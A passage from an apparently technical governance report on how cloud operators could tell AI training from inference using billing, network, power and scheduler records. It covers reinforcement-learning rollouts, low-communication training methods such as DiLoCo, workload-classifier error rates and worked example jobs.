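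Other projects have used far more chip time for this stage. The Beam model's four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips took at least 1.7 times as many chip-hours as its pretraining. If reinforcement learning averaged 13% utilization, as the two pools in the 70-billion-parameter example do, and pretraining averaged 40%, reinforcement learning would have used only a little over half as many FLOP as pretraining. Which stage used more compute could therefore depend on whether it is measured in chip-hours or FLOP.

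### Counting rollouts toward a threshold

A regulator could count only the passes that compute gradients, or add the rollouts the model trained on, the ones the developer discarded, and the work of scoring them. The table applies these options to the example, assuming that the developer generates twice as many rollouts as it uses and that a 70-billion-parameter judge reads all of them.

| What counts | FLOP per cycle | Relative to gradients only |
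|---|---|---|
| Gradient computation only | 1.4 × 10^19 | 1.0 |
| Plus rollouts used in training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 1.3 |
| Plus discarded rollouts | 2.3 × 10^19 | 1.7 |
| Plus scoring | 3.2 × 10^19 | 2.3 |

California's compute total includes, in Orrick's wording, "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The natural reading is that rollouts count, because the reinforcement-learning job can't run without them, but this wording doesn't mention them and leaves the treatment of judges unclear. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

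The EU's rules lead to a similar result on different grounds. Recital 111 of the AI Act counts compute used before deployment for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and gives synthetic data generation as an example. The European Commission's guidelines also count compute used to generate non-public synthetic data, including samples that are later discarded. Rollouts fit that rule, so the third row of the table is probably the minimum compute to count toward the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

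It is less clear whether the compute used to score rollouts counts. Scoring contributes directly to what the model learns, and the Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributes to capabilities, which suggests counting it. The guidelines exclude compute used to train reward models, which predict how good an answer is, and compute for evaluations that don't improve the model, but neither exclusion covers running a judge to score rollouts.

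Compute used to generate public synthetic data doesn't count toward the total, so a developer that published its rollouts might be able to leave them out. For models not being assessed for systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute more narrowly, as compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". A developer could argue that this includes only the gradient computation.

Some companies oppose counting synthetic data at all. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, asks the Commission to drop the requirement because much of the data a developer generates never reaches the final pretraining dataset. The objection has some force for pretraining, where developers may use data months after generating it. In reinforcement learning, generation and training are much more closely connected, because the trainers normally use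 rollouts within a few updates.

An operator can use weight synchronization to decide which inference to count as training. If a pool of chips repeatedly receives new weights from the trainers, its work probably belongs to the training run, whereas a pool that keeps the same weights for weeks is probably serving users. Some chips do both. Xiao and colleagues mention a system that borrows chips from an inference service for rollouts, so the operator would have to divide those chips' time between training and serving.

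Scoring is harder to attribute because the chips that do it may be outside both pools. RollArt can send scoring to a shared service that allocates chips only when needed, and a log of the customer's reserved machines would omit those chips. In one test, this raised the scoring chips' utilization from 6% to 88%.

### Whether the distinction still matters

The case against compute thresholds is that a model's capabilities increasingly depend on what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points to models that reason for longer or try a problem many times, software that turns a model into an agent, and compression that lets capable models run on consumer hardware. Ansari suggests that a capability otherwise requiring 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model used more computation per answer. If so, an operator could classify every job correctly and still miss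 a system with the capabilities the threshold is meant to catch.

The hundredfold figure is illustrative, not measured, but the direction of the argument is widely accepted. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes measuring capability with a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. Misclassifying a job would matter less under this measure because both training and inference compute would count.

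Ansari nevertheless defends thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve closer examination. The alternatives also have weaknesses. *Beyond Training* assesses 20 ways to govern inference, 15 of which rely on technology already in commercial use, but none is adequate against a state that runs models itself and has strong technical capabilities. Heavy inference also requires many chips, often rented from a cloud provider, so operators' records would remain useful if rules shifted toward inference.

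Another, more immediate reason to keep separating the workloads is that the current rules count rollouts but not answers to users, even though the same software on the same chips may produce both. Regulators mostly have to take developers' word for their total training compute. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical means of checking the reported figures. An operator's estimate of how much inference fed into training would be imprecise, but it could reveal that a developer had left out an entire pool of generators.

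## Recognising training that synchronizes less often

Many of the tests described so far detect copies of a model combining their gradients at every training step. Low-communication training makes those exchanges much rarer, much smaller or both. It divides the chips into groups, and each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their results. Traffic between groups can fall by a factor of thousands.

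### Why developers want fewer exchanges

Because ordinary training synchronizes at every step, developers put the chips in one place and join them with fast links. This limits a run to the power and space available at one site.

Developers can get around the limit by building a fast network between sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a 10-gigawatt training run in data centres beside 23 existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. It concludes that this is technically feasible with ordinary data parallelism. A run that spans several sites therefore need not use low-communication training, though developers without such a network have to exchange less data.

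Developers also want to spend less time waiting for slow or broken chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulates 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. Conventional training spent 58% of the available chip time on useful work, even when it could continue without the failed chips. Splitting the chips into eight loosely connected groups raised this to 88%.

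Loose connections also make it easier to combine different kinds of chip. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), describes using idle chips wherever they are and mixing two generations of TPU in one run.

### One round of DiLoCo

Most of these systems build on a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted from federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. One round has five stages:

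1. Every group starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own data for H steps, called local steps, without contacting the other groups.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights. The result is its outer gradient.
4. The groups average their outer gradients.
5. A second optimizer applies the average to the starting weights, and every group receives the result.

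With M groups, the average is

outer gradient = (1/M) × sum of (starting weights − group's new weights).

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two groups move it to 0.90 and 0.94. They have lowered it by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer uses momentum, so it also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

In the main experiment, eight groups trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged results every 500 steps. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary data-parallel training on the same amount of data. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

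A critic in *INTELLECT-1 Release*, an online discussion, objects that the single-copy baseline stopped too early to show how efficiently the eight groups used their compute. When the groups had used as much compute as that baseline, their perplexity had barely begun to fall from its peak. The objection is only partly right, because the 2023 experiments also included a single copy trained for eight times as many steps, using the same total compute as DiLoCo. That copy reached a perplexity of 14.72, better than DiLoCo's, but took eight times as long.

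### Spreading and overlapping the exchange

The original method still sends a full set of outer gradients in one burst, and the chips wait for it. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) made three changes. First, it divided the model's layers into fragments and exchanged each at a different time. With 100 local steps and two fragments, for example, one fragment is exchanged at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. Second, the chips kept training while the data was in transit. Letting this overlap last up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. Third, the groups sent each number in four bits.

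In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model trained with 250 billion tokens, ordinary training exchanged 4,418 TB between two groups, while the full method exchanged 11 TB. Both reached a loss of 2.45. The full method cut traffic 400-fold by exchanging data 100 times less often and using a quarter as many bits each time.

Google's later system, Decoupled DiLoCo, also stops the groups from waiting for each other. Each group sends fragments of the model to a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors. The synchronizer combines the fragments that arrive in time and sends back the updated weights. In the experiments, the system divided the model into 24 fragments and exchanged one at every step.

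This schedule would produce a traffic pattern on the links between groups that repeats every step. If the Llama 3.1 405B run had used it with two-byte numbers, each group would have sent about 34 GB every 6.2 seconds. The fragment holding the embedding table was much larger than the others, which were roughly equal in size, so an operator might also see one unusually large transfer every 24 steps.

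Other systems exchange data at less regular intervals. *Not Every Sync Is Safe* (2026) treats each exchange as an event that the operator can schedule around production traffic on shared machines. A search for perfectly even intervals could miss a job scheduled this way.

### Compressing the exchange

Developers can compress outer gradients by using fewer bits for each number or by sending only the largest numbers. Both methods can damage training. In tests of Decoupled DiLoCo on a 2-billion-parameter model, four-bit numbers raised the loss by 0.09%, but two-bit numbers raised it by 32%. Streaming DiLoCo reports that replacing some values with zero was significantly worse than lowering precision.

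*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless used two-bit numbers and left out more than 98% of the values. Its method, SparseLoCo, relies on error feedback, in which each group stores what it did not send and adds most of it to the next round's update. Error feedback probably explains much of the difference from the earlier tests.

SparseLoCo divides the outer gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends the 64 largest in each. Every number takes two bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block, so the average is

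64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter.

This is about 146 times less than sending every number in 32 bits, which matches the reported compression ratio. It is about 73 times less than sending the 16-bit gradients in the earlier bandwidth calculation.

### The largest runs so far

Two of the runs below trained a model on about a trillion tokens. The other two mainly tested a system.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Chips | Local steps | Training time and exchange time per round |
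|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | 100 | 38 minutes, then 8.3 minutes |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | up to 20 groups, usually of 8 B200s | 30 | 20 minutes, then 70 seconds |
| Decoupled DiLoCo test, 2026 | 12 billion | not given | 8 groups in four US regions | 24 for each fragment | exchange overlaps with training |
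| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100s in five US data centres | about 10 | 100 minutes, then 22 minutes |

INTELLECT-1 came from Prime Intellect, a company that trains models over the internet. Lidin and colleagues later trained Covenant-72B, a model seven times as large, with much shorter pauses. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a still larger model from the company Macrocosmos, but the run stopped after about two days because of its cost. A blog post by the vendor 0G, *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training*, describes a training framework demonstrated at 107 billion parameters in 2025, but it doesn't present a finished model either. Covenant-72B is therefore the best evidence that low-communication methods can complete a large run.

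Covenant-72B's quality is harder to judge because there is no matching model trained in the ordinary way. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.5% for K2, a conventionally trained model of similar size. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6% against K2's 82.9%. The models were trained on different data, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the training method. *ImportAI 449* compares Covenant-72B's performance to Llama 2's, which Meta released in 2023.

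Google's experiments are better controlled but smaller. A model with 9 billion parameters, trained with Decoupled DiLoCo across eight groups, averaged 68.0% on text tests, compared with 67.8% for ordinary training, and 55.3% on image tests, compared with 56.2%. Google's researchers note that *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), an experiment with a small open-source training program, found worse results than ordinary training even during pretraining.

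Lidin and colleagues report bandwidth limits of 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. At 0.22 bits per parameter, each eight-chip group would upload about 2 GB per round, which would take 143 seconds at the stated limit, twice as long as the whole reported exchange. The figures would fit better if the limits applied to each chip instead of each group.

Google's 12-billion-parameter test used links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second between regions. Douillard reports that it ran more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. However, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a developer planning a large conventional run would arrange more bandwidth.

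These runs are still small by legal standards. By the 6ND rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5% of the EU's threshold and one-eightieth of the Llama run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet-trained models used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Compute for internet-based training was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. Epoch AI doubts that internet-based projects will gather enough chips to catch up this decade. A large company could reach that scale sooner by using the same methods to connect its own data centres.

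### What would change in the Llama run

In the earlier comparison of gradients with tokens, each 128-chip group in the Llama run sent 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. With 500 local steps, the time between exchanges would be

500 × 6.2 seconds = 3,100 seconds, or about 52 minutes.

Without compression, each exchange would still involve 810 GB. Combining 100 times fewer exchanges with 100-fold compression would reduce the average rate to

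131 GB per second / (100 × 100) ≈ 13 MB per second.

The table compares this with the settings of published methods. It counts one upload per group and assumes the step time stays the same.

| Method applied to Llama 3.1 405B | Time between exchanges | Data sent per exchange | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.2 seconds | 810 GB | 131 GB/s |
| 500 local steps, 16-bit numbers | 52 minutes | 810 GB | 260 MB/s |
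| 100 local steps, 4-bit numbers | 10 minutes | 203 GB | 330 MB/s |
| 30 local steps, SparseLoCo | 3 minutes | 11 GB | 60 MB/s |
| 100 local steps, 100-fold compression | 10 minutes | 8.1 GB | 13 MB/s |

The last row goes further than Covenant-72B did in both respects, so it is a plausible extension of current methods but has not been tested on a model of this size. Its 13 MB per second is still about 150 times the rate at which 128 chips would receive prompts, and about 100 times the bandwidth cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested. But it is a small fraction of the 21 GB per second that a prefill group could send in KV caches, so an operator could not recognise it by volume if the two shared a link.

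A group can receive much more data than it sends, which could mislead an analyst who expects training traffic to be balanced. In Covenant-72B, each group uploaded one compressed update and downloaded the updates from all the other selected groups. With 20 groups and SparseLoCo's settings, a Llama group would upload 60 MB per second on average and download about 1.1 GB per second.

### What an operator can still see

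Each group trains in the ordinary way between exchanges. Suppose Meta had divided its 16,384 chips into eight groups of 2,048, each with 16 copies of the model. Within a group, the copies would still combine their gradients every 6.2 seconds. By the ring formula, each chip would send 11.9 GB per step, compared with 12.6 GB in the original run. An operator hosting one group would see almost the same pattern as in that run.

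The operator could therefore recognise the job as training as easily as before, but would find it harder to estimate the size of the whole run. Each group would perform about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold, while the complete run would use almost four times the threshold. The operator would have to find out whether several training jobs belonged to the same run.

Flow records may show no direct traffic between the groups. Covenant-72B's groups exchanged updates through Cloudflare's online storage, and Decoupled DiLoCo's groups normally communicate only with the synchronizer. LLMPrism would therefore treat each group as a separate job in both cases.

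An analyst could instead look for jobs that exchange similar amounts of data with the same outside address at about the same times. Two-way transfers help rule out checkpoint writes and weight synchronization, which go mainly one way. In DiLoCo, each group sends an update and receives one, and also exchanges gradients internally if it holds several copies of the model.

This comparison requires records from all the groups. If the groups are at different providers, each provider sees only its own part. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large run, so a treaty that limited training might require monitoring fairly small data centres.

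Scheduler records can help identify this kind of training because each group normally holds a fixed set of chips for weeks. The total number of chips across groups may vary more. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, but an average of only 16.9 took part in each round. Google also tested a run that grew from four groups to as many as 16 when spare chips became available, in a pattern meant to resemble day and night. Such a job could expand when demand for inference falls, whereas an inference service that scales with demand would shrink.

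Training that synchronizes less often still saves checkpoints. Groups have different weights and optimizer states between exchanges, so Decoupled DiLoCo saves a checkpoint for each group. With eight groups, a Llama-sized run could save about 45 TB at a time instead of 5.7 TB. An analyst who treated the total as one model's checkpoint would overestimate the model's size by a factor of eight.

### How small a group can be

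In DiLoCo and most of its successors, each group must hold a complete copy of the model and its optimizer state. For Llama, that takes at least 11 eight-chip H100 servers. DiLoCo also stores the starting weights and the outer optimizer's momentum, which add about eight bytes per parameter in 32-bit precision. Keeping these in the chips' own memory would raise the minimum to 16 servers, or 128 chips, before counting intermediate results. Developers can avoid most of the increase by keeping the extra data in the servers' main memory.

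Splitting a run into many small groups also makes training less efficient, because the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges. In the 2023 experiments, going from 16 to 64 groups quadrupled compute but barely changed perplexity.

Epoch AI estimates the loss from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). Going from one group to eight had the same effect as reducing training compute by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same cost, the Llama run would need these amounts to produce an equally good model:

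| Groups | Chips per group | Compute needed | Uninterrupted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,384 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 67 days |
| 8 | 2,048 | 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 100 days |
| 128 | 128 | 9.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 173 days |

The last row is a rough extrapolation, and Google's newer results suggest that the penalty can be smaller. Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched ordinary training with eight groups, and a 2-billion-parameter model scored only slightly lower with 16. Nobody has published a comparable test with a hundred groups and a model as large as Llama.

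Orion-100B avoids the memory limit by splitting each copy of the model into 16 pipeline stages and placing each stage on a single chip. The chips must exchange intermediate results throughout training, and Macrocosmos compressed each transfer from 140.6 MB to 2.2 MB. Cruz reports that training ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data centre, not counting the pauses to synchronize weights. An operator hosting one of these chips could see frequent small transfers to and from chips at other sites, including gradients, which pass back along a pipeline only during training, but it would not see a group of chips exchanging gradients internally.

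## Combining the signals and counting the errors

Almost every sign of training in an operator's records can also come from another kind of job. For example, mixture-of-experts inference produces balanced traffic, and scientific simulations save checkpoints at regular intervals. An operator therefore has to combine several signs and know how often the combined judgement will be wrong.

### From billing records to the customer's declaration

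In March 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed starting with the evidence that is easiest to collect. Billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, which is enough to rule out a large training run for most customers. The operator then examines technical records for the remaining customers, using either thresholds set by hand or a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples. The operator compares the result with what the customer declared, and investigates further if the two disagree or the classifier's result is uncertain.

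One estimate for the billing stage is that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilization. By the hardware method, those chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, and 38,000 would be enough to reach the 10^26-operation threshold. An operator using 60,000 chips as a cutoff would therefore miss some runs that reach the threshold.

For the technical stage, Heim and colleagues expected a large run to use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant utilization, communicate in patterns that fit the known forms of parallelism, and generate little internet traffic. To prepare a classifier, a provider would list the hardware configurations that make such a run practical, collect labelled records of jobs on each, and test the classifier on those records. Providers with similar hardware could pool their records.

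Classifiers have reached 95% accuracy on data from more than 3,000 jobs in the MIT Supercloud dataset, but they probably would not do as well on commercial clouds, because researchers ran most of those jobs, on only a few hardware configurations. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turn the proposal into a rule. If the customer declares that a job is training, the operator accepts the declaration. Otherwise, the operator compares the job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers with three thresholds. The job is classed as "training" if it reaches all three, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none. Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24 operations for the first threshold,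 a hundredth of 10^26, because several smaller jobs may belong to the same run.

Seferis and Fist argue for the rule but did not test it on data. They accept more false alarms to miss fewer training runs, since only a few companies can afford runs of this size. But all three thresholds measure quantity, so a large inference service that moves KV caches between servers could reach all of them.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (July 2025) described progress on workload monitoring as too slow. Several groups published classifier tests the following year, but most measured activity at the chip or the power supply rather than on the network.

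### What the classifier tests measured

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, with 1,404 runs recorded on nine GPU models, using machines with up to eight GPUs. The test used nine counters that Nvidia's driver software can report once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over the chip's connection to its server. A model that combines the votes of 400 decision trees classified 30-second windows of each run.

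The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training (its false-positive rate). These figures cover 1,396 runs, which must include nearly all of the 421 runs with disguised training, although the paper presents them as a baseline for undisguised jobs.

For undisguised jobs alone, the classifier's accuracy averaged 97.6% on workloads left out of its training data and was above 99% for every GPU model left out. Unfamiliar workloads therefore caused more errors than unfamiliar hardware. A cloud operator would also need access to the counters, which a customer who rents a bare machine normally controls.

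A sensor on the power cable avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply to one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. The optimizer's update was the most recognisable part of training, probably because memory speed limits it and it draws less power than the forward and backward passes.

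Those results did not fully carry over to another set of recordings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier to new measurements from an H200. One version labelled 100% of prefill windows as training, and the other 2.4%. Prefill and training both keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, which could explain the confusion, but differences in sampling rate and filtering may also have contributed.

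Kimpson's own method checks the customer's declaration directly. It learns only from recordings of declared work, here prefill, decoding and idle time, and raises an alarm for anything that looks different. It flagged all the undisguised training in the development data and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But less than half an hour of that was inference and the rest was idle, so the test is weak evidence of how often a busy service would trigger false alarms.

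An alarm from this method indicates that work is undeclared, but not whether it is training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings the monitor learned from, it flagged all of the prefill too. A company serving many models would therefore have to declare and record every kind of work it runs.

Power readings for a whole facility are easier to collect, but less evidence shows how well they work. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a data centre whose power rises while chips compute and falls while they exchange gradients. The paper's method follows this cycle even if the frequency drifts. In five-minute windows, with a meter taking at least two readings per second, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

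The 1% rate depends on a model of inference power that the researchers had not checked against measurements. They acknowledge that prefill servers under sustained load and large batches of inference could have a similar cycle. Their method looks only for cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, which excludes the 6.2-second step of the Llama 3.1 405B run. An operator could search for slower cycles by analysing longer stretches of the recording at a time.

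Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) conclude in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power readings alone put only loose limits on how much computation a job used, so an operator still needs chip counts and rental times to estimate it. Deliberate disguise also lowered accuracy in the chip-counter and current-probe tests.

Fewer tests use network features. Popeanga (2025) calculated 203 features for each network flow in *Application identification in data centres* and used them to distinguish three data-centre programs with perfect accuracy, but none of the programs trained an AI model. Popeanga found no earlier research on classifying application traffic inside data centres. *LLMPrism* uses flow records from AI jobs but assumes the jobs are training, so neither study measured how often a classifier using flow records would confuse AI training with inference.

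### False alarms when training is rare

A classifier can do well in a test and still produce mostly false alarms in use, if training is much rarer in use than in the test. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, 97.4% of the windows flagged as training really were training. But the classifier's error rates imply that about 54% of all the windows came from training, and the share on a commercial cloud could be much lower.

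Suppose an operator has 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and that the classifier's error rates for whole jobs are the same as for windows. It would raise

100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 true alarms and

9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 false alarms.

Only 25% of the alarms would be correct. The classifier's overall accuracy would be 97%, lower than the 99% an operator would get by labelling every job "not training".

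Filtering jobs by size first can remove most false alarms. Most jobs on the clusters described earlier were small, so an operator might reasonably examine only the largest 5%. The table compares three cases. In the third, the cloud hosts many large inference services, and only five of its training jobs pass the filter.

| Jobs examined | Training jobs | Other jobs | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
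|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| Largest 500, including all training | 100 | 400 | 99 | 12 | 89% |
| Largest 200, mostly inference | 5 | 195 | 5 | 6 | 45% |

The filter always reduces the number of false alarms, but it makes each alarm more reliable only if it raises the proportion of training jobs among the jobs examined. With these error rates, most alarms are correct only if training makes up more than about 3% of those jobs.

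The filter also removes small training jobs, which may still count toward a model's total, so the operator should add up an account's chip-hours before discarding its small jobs.

Applying window error rates to whole jobs is a simplification. A one-hour job contains 120 windows of 30 seconds. If errors were independent and the operator acted on any flagged window, the chance of a false alarm for a job that wasn't training would be

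1 − (1 − 0.0306)^120 ≈ 98%.

Requiring more than half the windows to be flagged would reduce this rate almost to zero. But in practice, windows from the same job resemble each other, so the true rate for either rule could be very different. An operator would have to measure it on complete jobs.

Kimpson and colleagues combine windows more carefully. For each five-minute window, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 simulated windows without a large training run that score at least as high. They convert p to 1/(2√p), multiply the results for successive windows, and raise an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, so five such windows in a row are enough to raise an alarm. A typical window from inference, with p = 0.5, multiplies it by 0.7. In simulations of 2,000 days without a large training run, the method raised three false alarms.

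This works if false alarms occur roughly at random from one window to the next. A batch inference job with a regular cycle could score high in every window, and watching it for longer would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. Correcting this error requires a different type of record.

A second record helps more when it is independent of the first. An alarm from the chip-counter classifier multiplies the odds of training by 0.989/0.0306, or about 32. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:3. An independent second sign that was ten times as common in training as in other jobs would raise them to about 3:1 in favour of training. A second sign with the same cause as the first would add less. For example, a single batch inference job could produce steady cycles in both power and network traffic.

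### A decision table

The tests above did not measure such ratios for gradient exchanges, restarts or checkpoints, so the readings in the table below are based mainly on how each kind of job works. An operator should check them against labelled jobs before relying on them.

| Signs that occur together | Likely reading | Main confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Steady step time for weeks, gradient exchanges, large regular checkpoints, no model read at the start | pretraining | continued pretraining from weights the customer already had on local disks |
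| The same traffic and checkpoints, but a model read at the start and much less compute | full fine-tuning | the last part of a longer run |
| Balanced pipeline traffic, very small gradient exchanges, small checkpoints | LoRA fine-tuning | pretraining a small model |
| One-way transfers of varying size, load that follows requests, copies that fail separately | inference | the generators in reinforcement learning |
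| Constant load, regular cycle, no checkpoints | batch inference | training that saves its checkpoints elsewhere |
| Gradient exchanges in one pool, repeated weight transfers from it to another | reinforcement learning | pretraining with frequent evaluation |
| Ordinary training traffic, plus regular two-way exchanges with an outside address | one group in a low-communication run | a separate training job that uses remote storage |
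| One scale-up domain, almost no traffic between its chips on the switched network | undetermined | any small job |

The table omits numerical precision because Scher and Thiergart consider it unlikely to separate training from inference reliably. Monitoring whether the weights in a chip's memory change would be more direct, but Scher and Thiergart estimate that this could take up to three years to develop. Ansari writes that classification becomes less accurate when a run is spread across several providers.

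### Three invented jobs

**A large job with a matching declaration.** A customer rents 2,048 H100s for 30 days and declares pretraining. The flow records show gradient exchanges with a constant step time, and the whole job stops whenever a server fails. The job loads no existing model when it starts, and it writes 980 GB to storage every 40 minutes.

All of this fits the first row of the table. At 14 bytes per parameter, the checkpoints suggest a model of 70 billion parameters. At 400 TFLOP/s per chip, the job performs about 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a dense model of that size on 5 trillion tokens. Even with 8-bit arithmetic at 60% utilization, the total would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold. The operator can accept the declaration, and needs to investigate further only if the customer has other jobs that might contribute to the same model.

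**A large job that resembles training only in traffic volume** Another customer rents 1,280 H100s for 30 days and declares the work as inference. Some servers send tens of gigabytes per second to others, but little comes back, and the destinations keep changing. Traffic rises during the day and falls at night. When a server fails, the others keep working. The storage log shows 140 GB reads when copies of the model start, but no regular large writes.

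Seferis and Fist's rule might label this job as training. At their peak rate, the chips could perform 3.3 × 10^24 operations in 30 days, more than the suggested threshold of 10^24. They could also reach 10^26 in about two and a half years, which is probably fast enough to exceed the threshold for operations per second. The traffic between servers could exceed the third threshold. But the direction of the transfers, the daily cycle and the separate failures point to inference. Generators in reinforcement learning could produce some of the same signs, so the operator should also check whether the servers repeatedly receive new weights from a training job.

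**An ambiguous job.** A third customer rents one 72-chip Vera Rubin rack for ten days and declares batch inference. The chips exchange almost no data through the switched network, and the rack's power use is steady, with a regular cycle. The job reads 140 GB at the start and then writes about 3 GB every hour. The storage log keeps only hourly totals.

Those writes could be checkpoints from LoRA fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model, or they could be generated text. At four bytes per token, 3 GB is 750 million tokens, or about 208,000 per second. Generating them with a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 10% of the rack's peak 16-bit arithmetic rate, which is plausible for large batches. The lack of gradient traffic doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because any gradients would stay inside the rack. The regular power cycle also fits both.

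The job is too small to create, by itself, a model that the EU presumes to have systemic risk. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, the rack would perform about 10^23 FLOP in ten days. At 60% utilization in 8-bit arithmetic, it would perform 6.5 × 10^23, still under 7% of the EU's threshold. But if the job is fine-tuning, it could exceed the lower fallback threshold for modifying another company's model, 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

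The operator could check the sizes of individual files, because LoRA checkpoints should be almost identical in size while batches of generated text should vary. It could also ask the customer what the files contain. If the operator still can't tell which they are, it should record the job as possible fine-tuning and include its compute in the upper limit for the account.
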